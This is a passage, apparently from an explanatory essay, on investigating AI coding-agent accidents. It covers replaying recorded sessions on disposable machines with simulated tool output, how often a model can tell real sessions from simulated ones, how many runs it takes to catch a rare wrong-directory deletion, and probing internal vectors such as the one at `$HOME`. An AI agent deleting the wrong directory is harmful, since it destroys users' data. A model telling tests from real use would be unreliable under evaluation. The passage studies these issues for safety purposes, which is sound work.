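Repeat runs have to start from the same point, on a disposable copy of the computer. OpenAI already does something close to this before it releases a model. It takes recorded coding sessions, has the new model continue them from a fixed point, and uses another model to simulate the tools' responses. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real session from a pair, it picked the simulated one 42% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so the simulations are fairly realistic.

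If an agent deletes the wrong directory once in a thousand attempts, 100 repeat runs have a 90% chance of showing no error ($0.999^{100}\approx 0.90$). The researchers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They would need many more to compare two versions of the prompt, because the comparison requires several errors.

Even then, repeat runs would show which features of the context cause the error, but not whether the model held the right pairing when it made the error. To find that out, researchers would need to examine the model's internal vectors, for instance to check whether the vector at `$HOME` in the delete command represents the real directory or the temporary one. The models in these accidents are closed, so only Anthropic and OpenAI could do this now.
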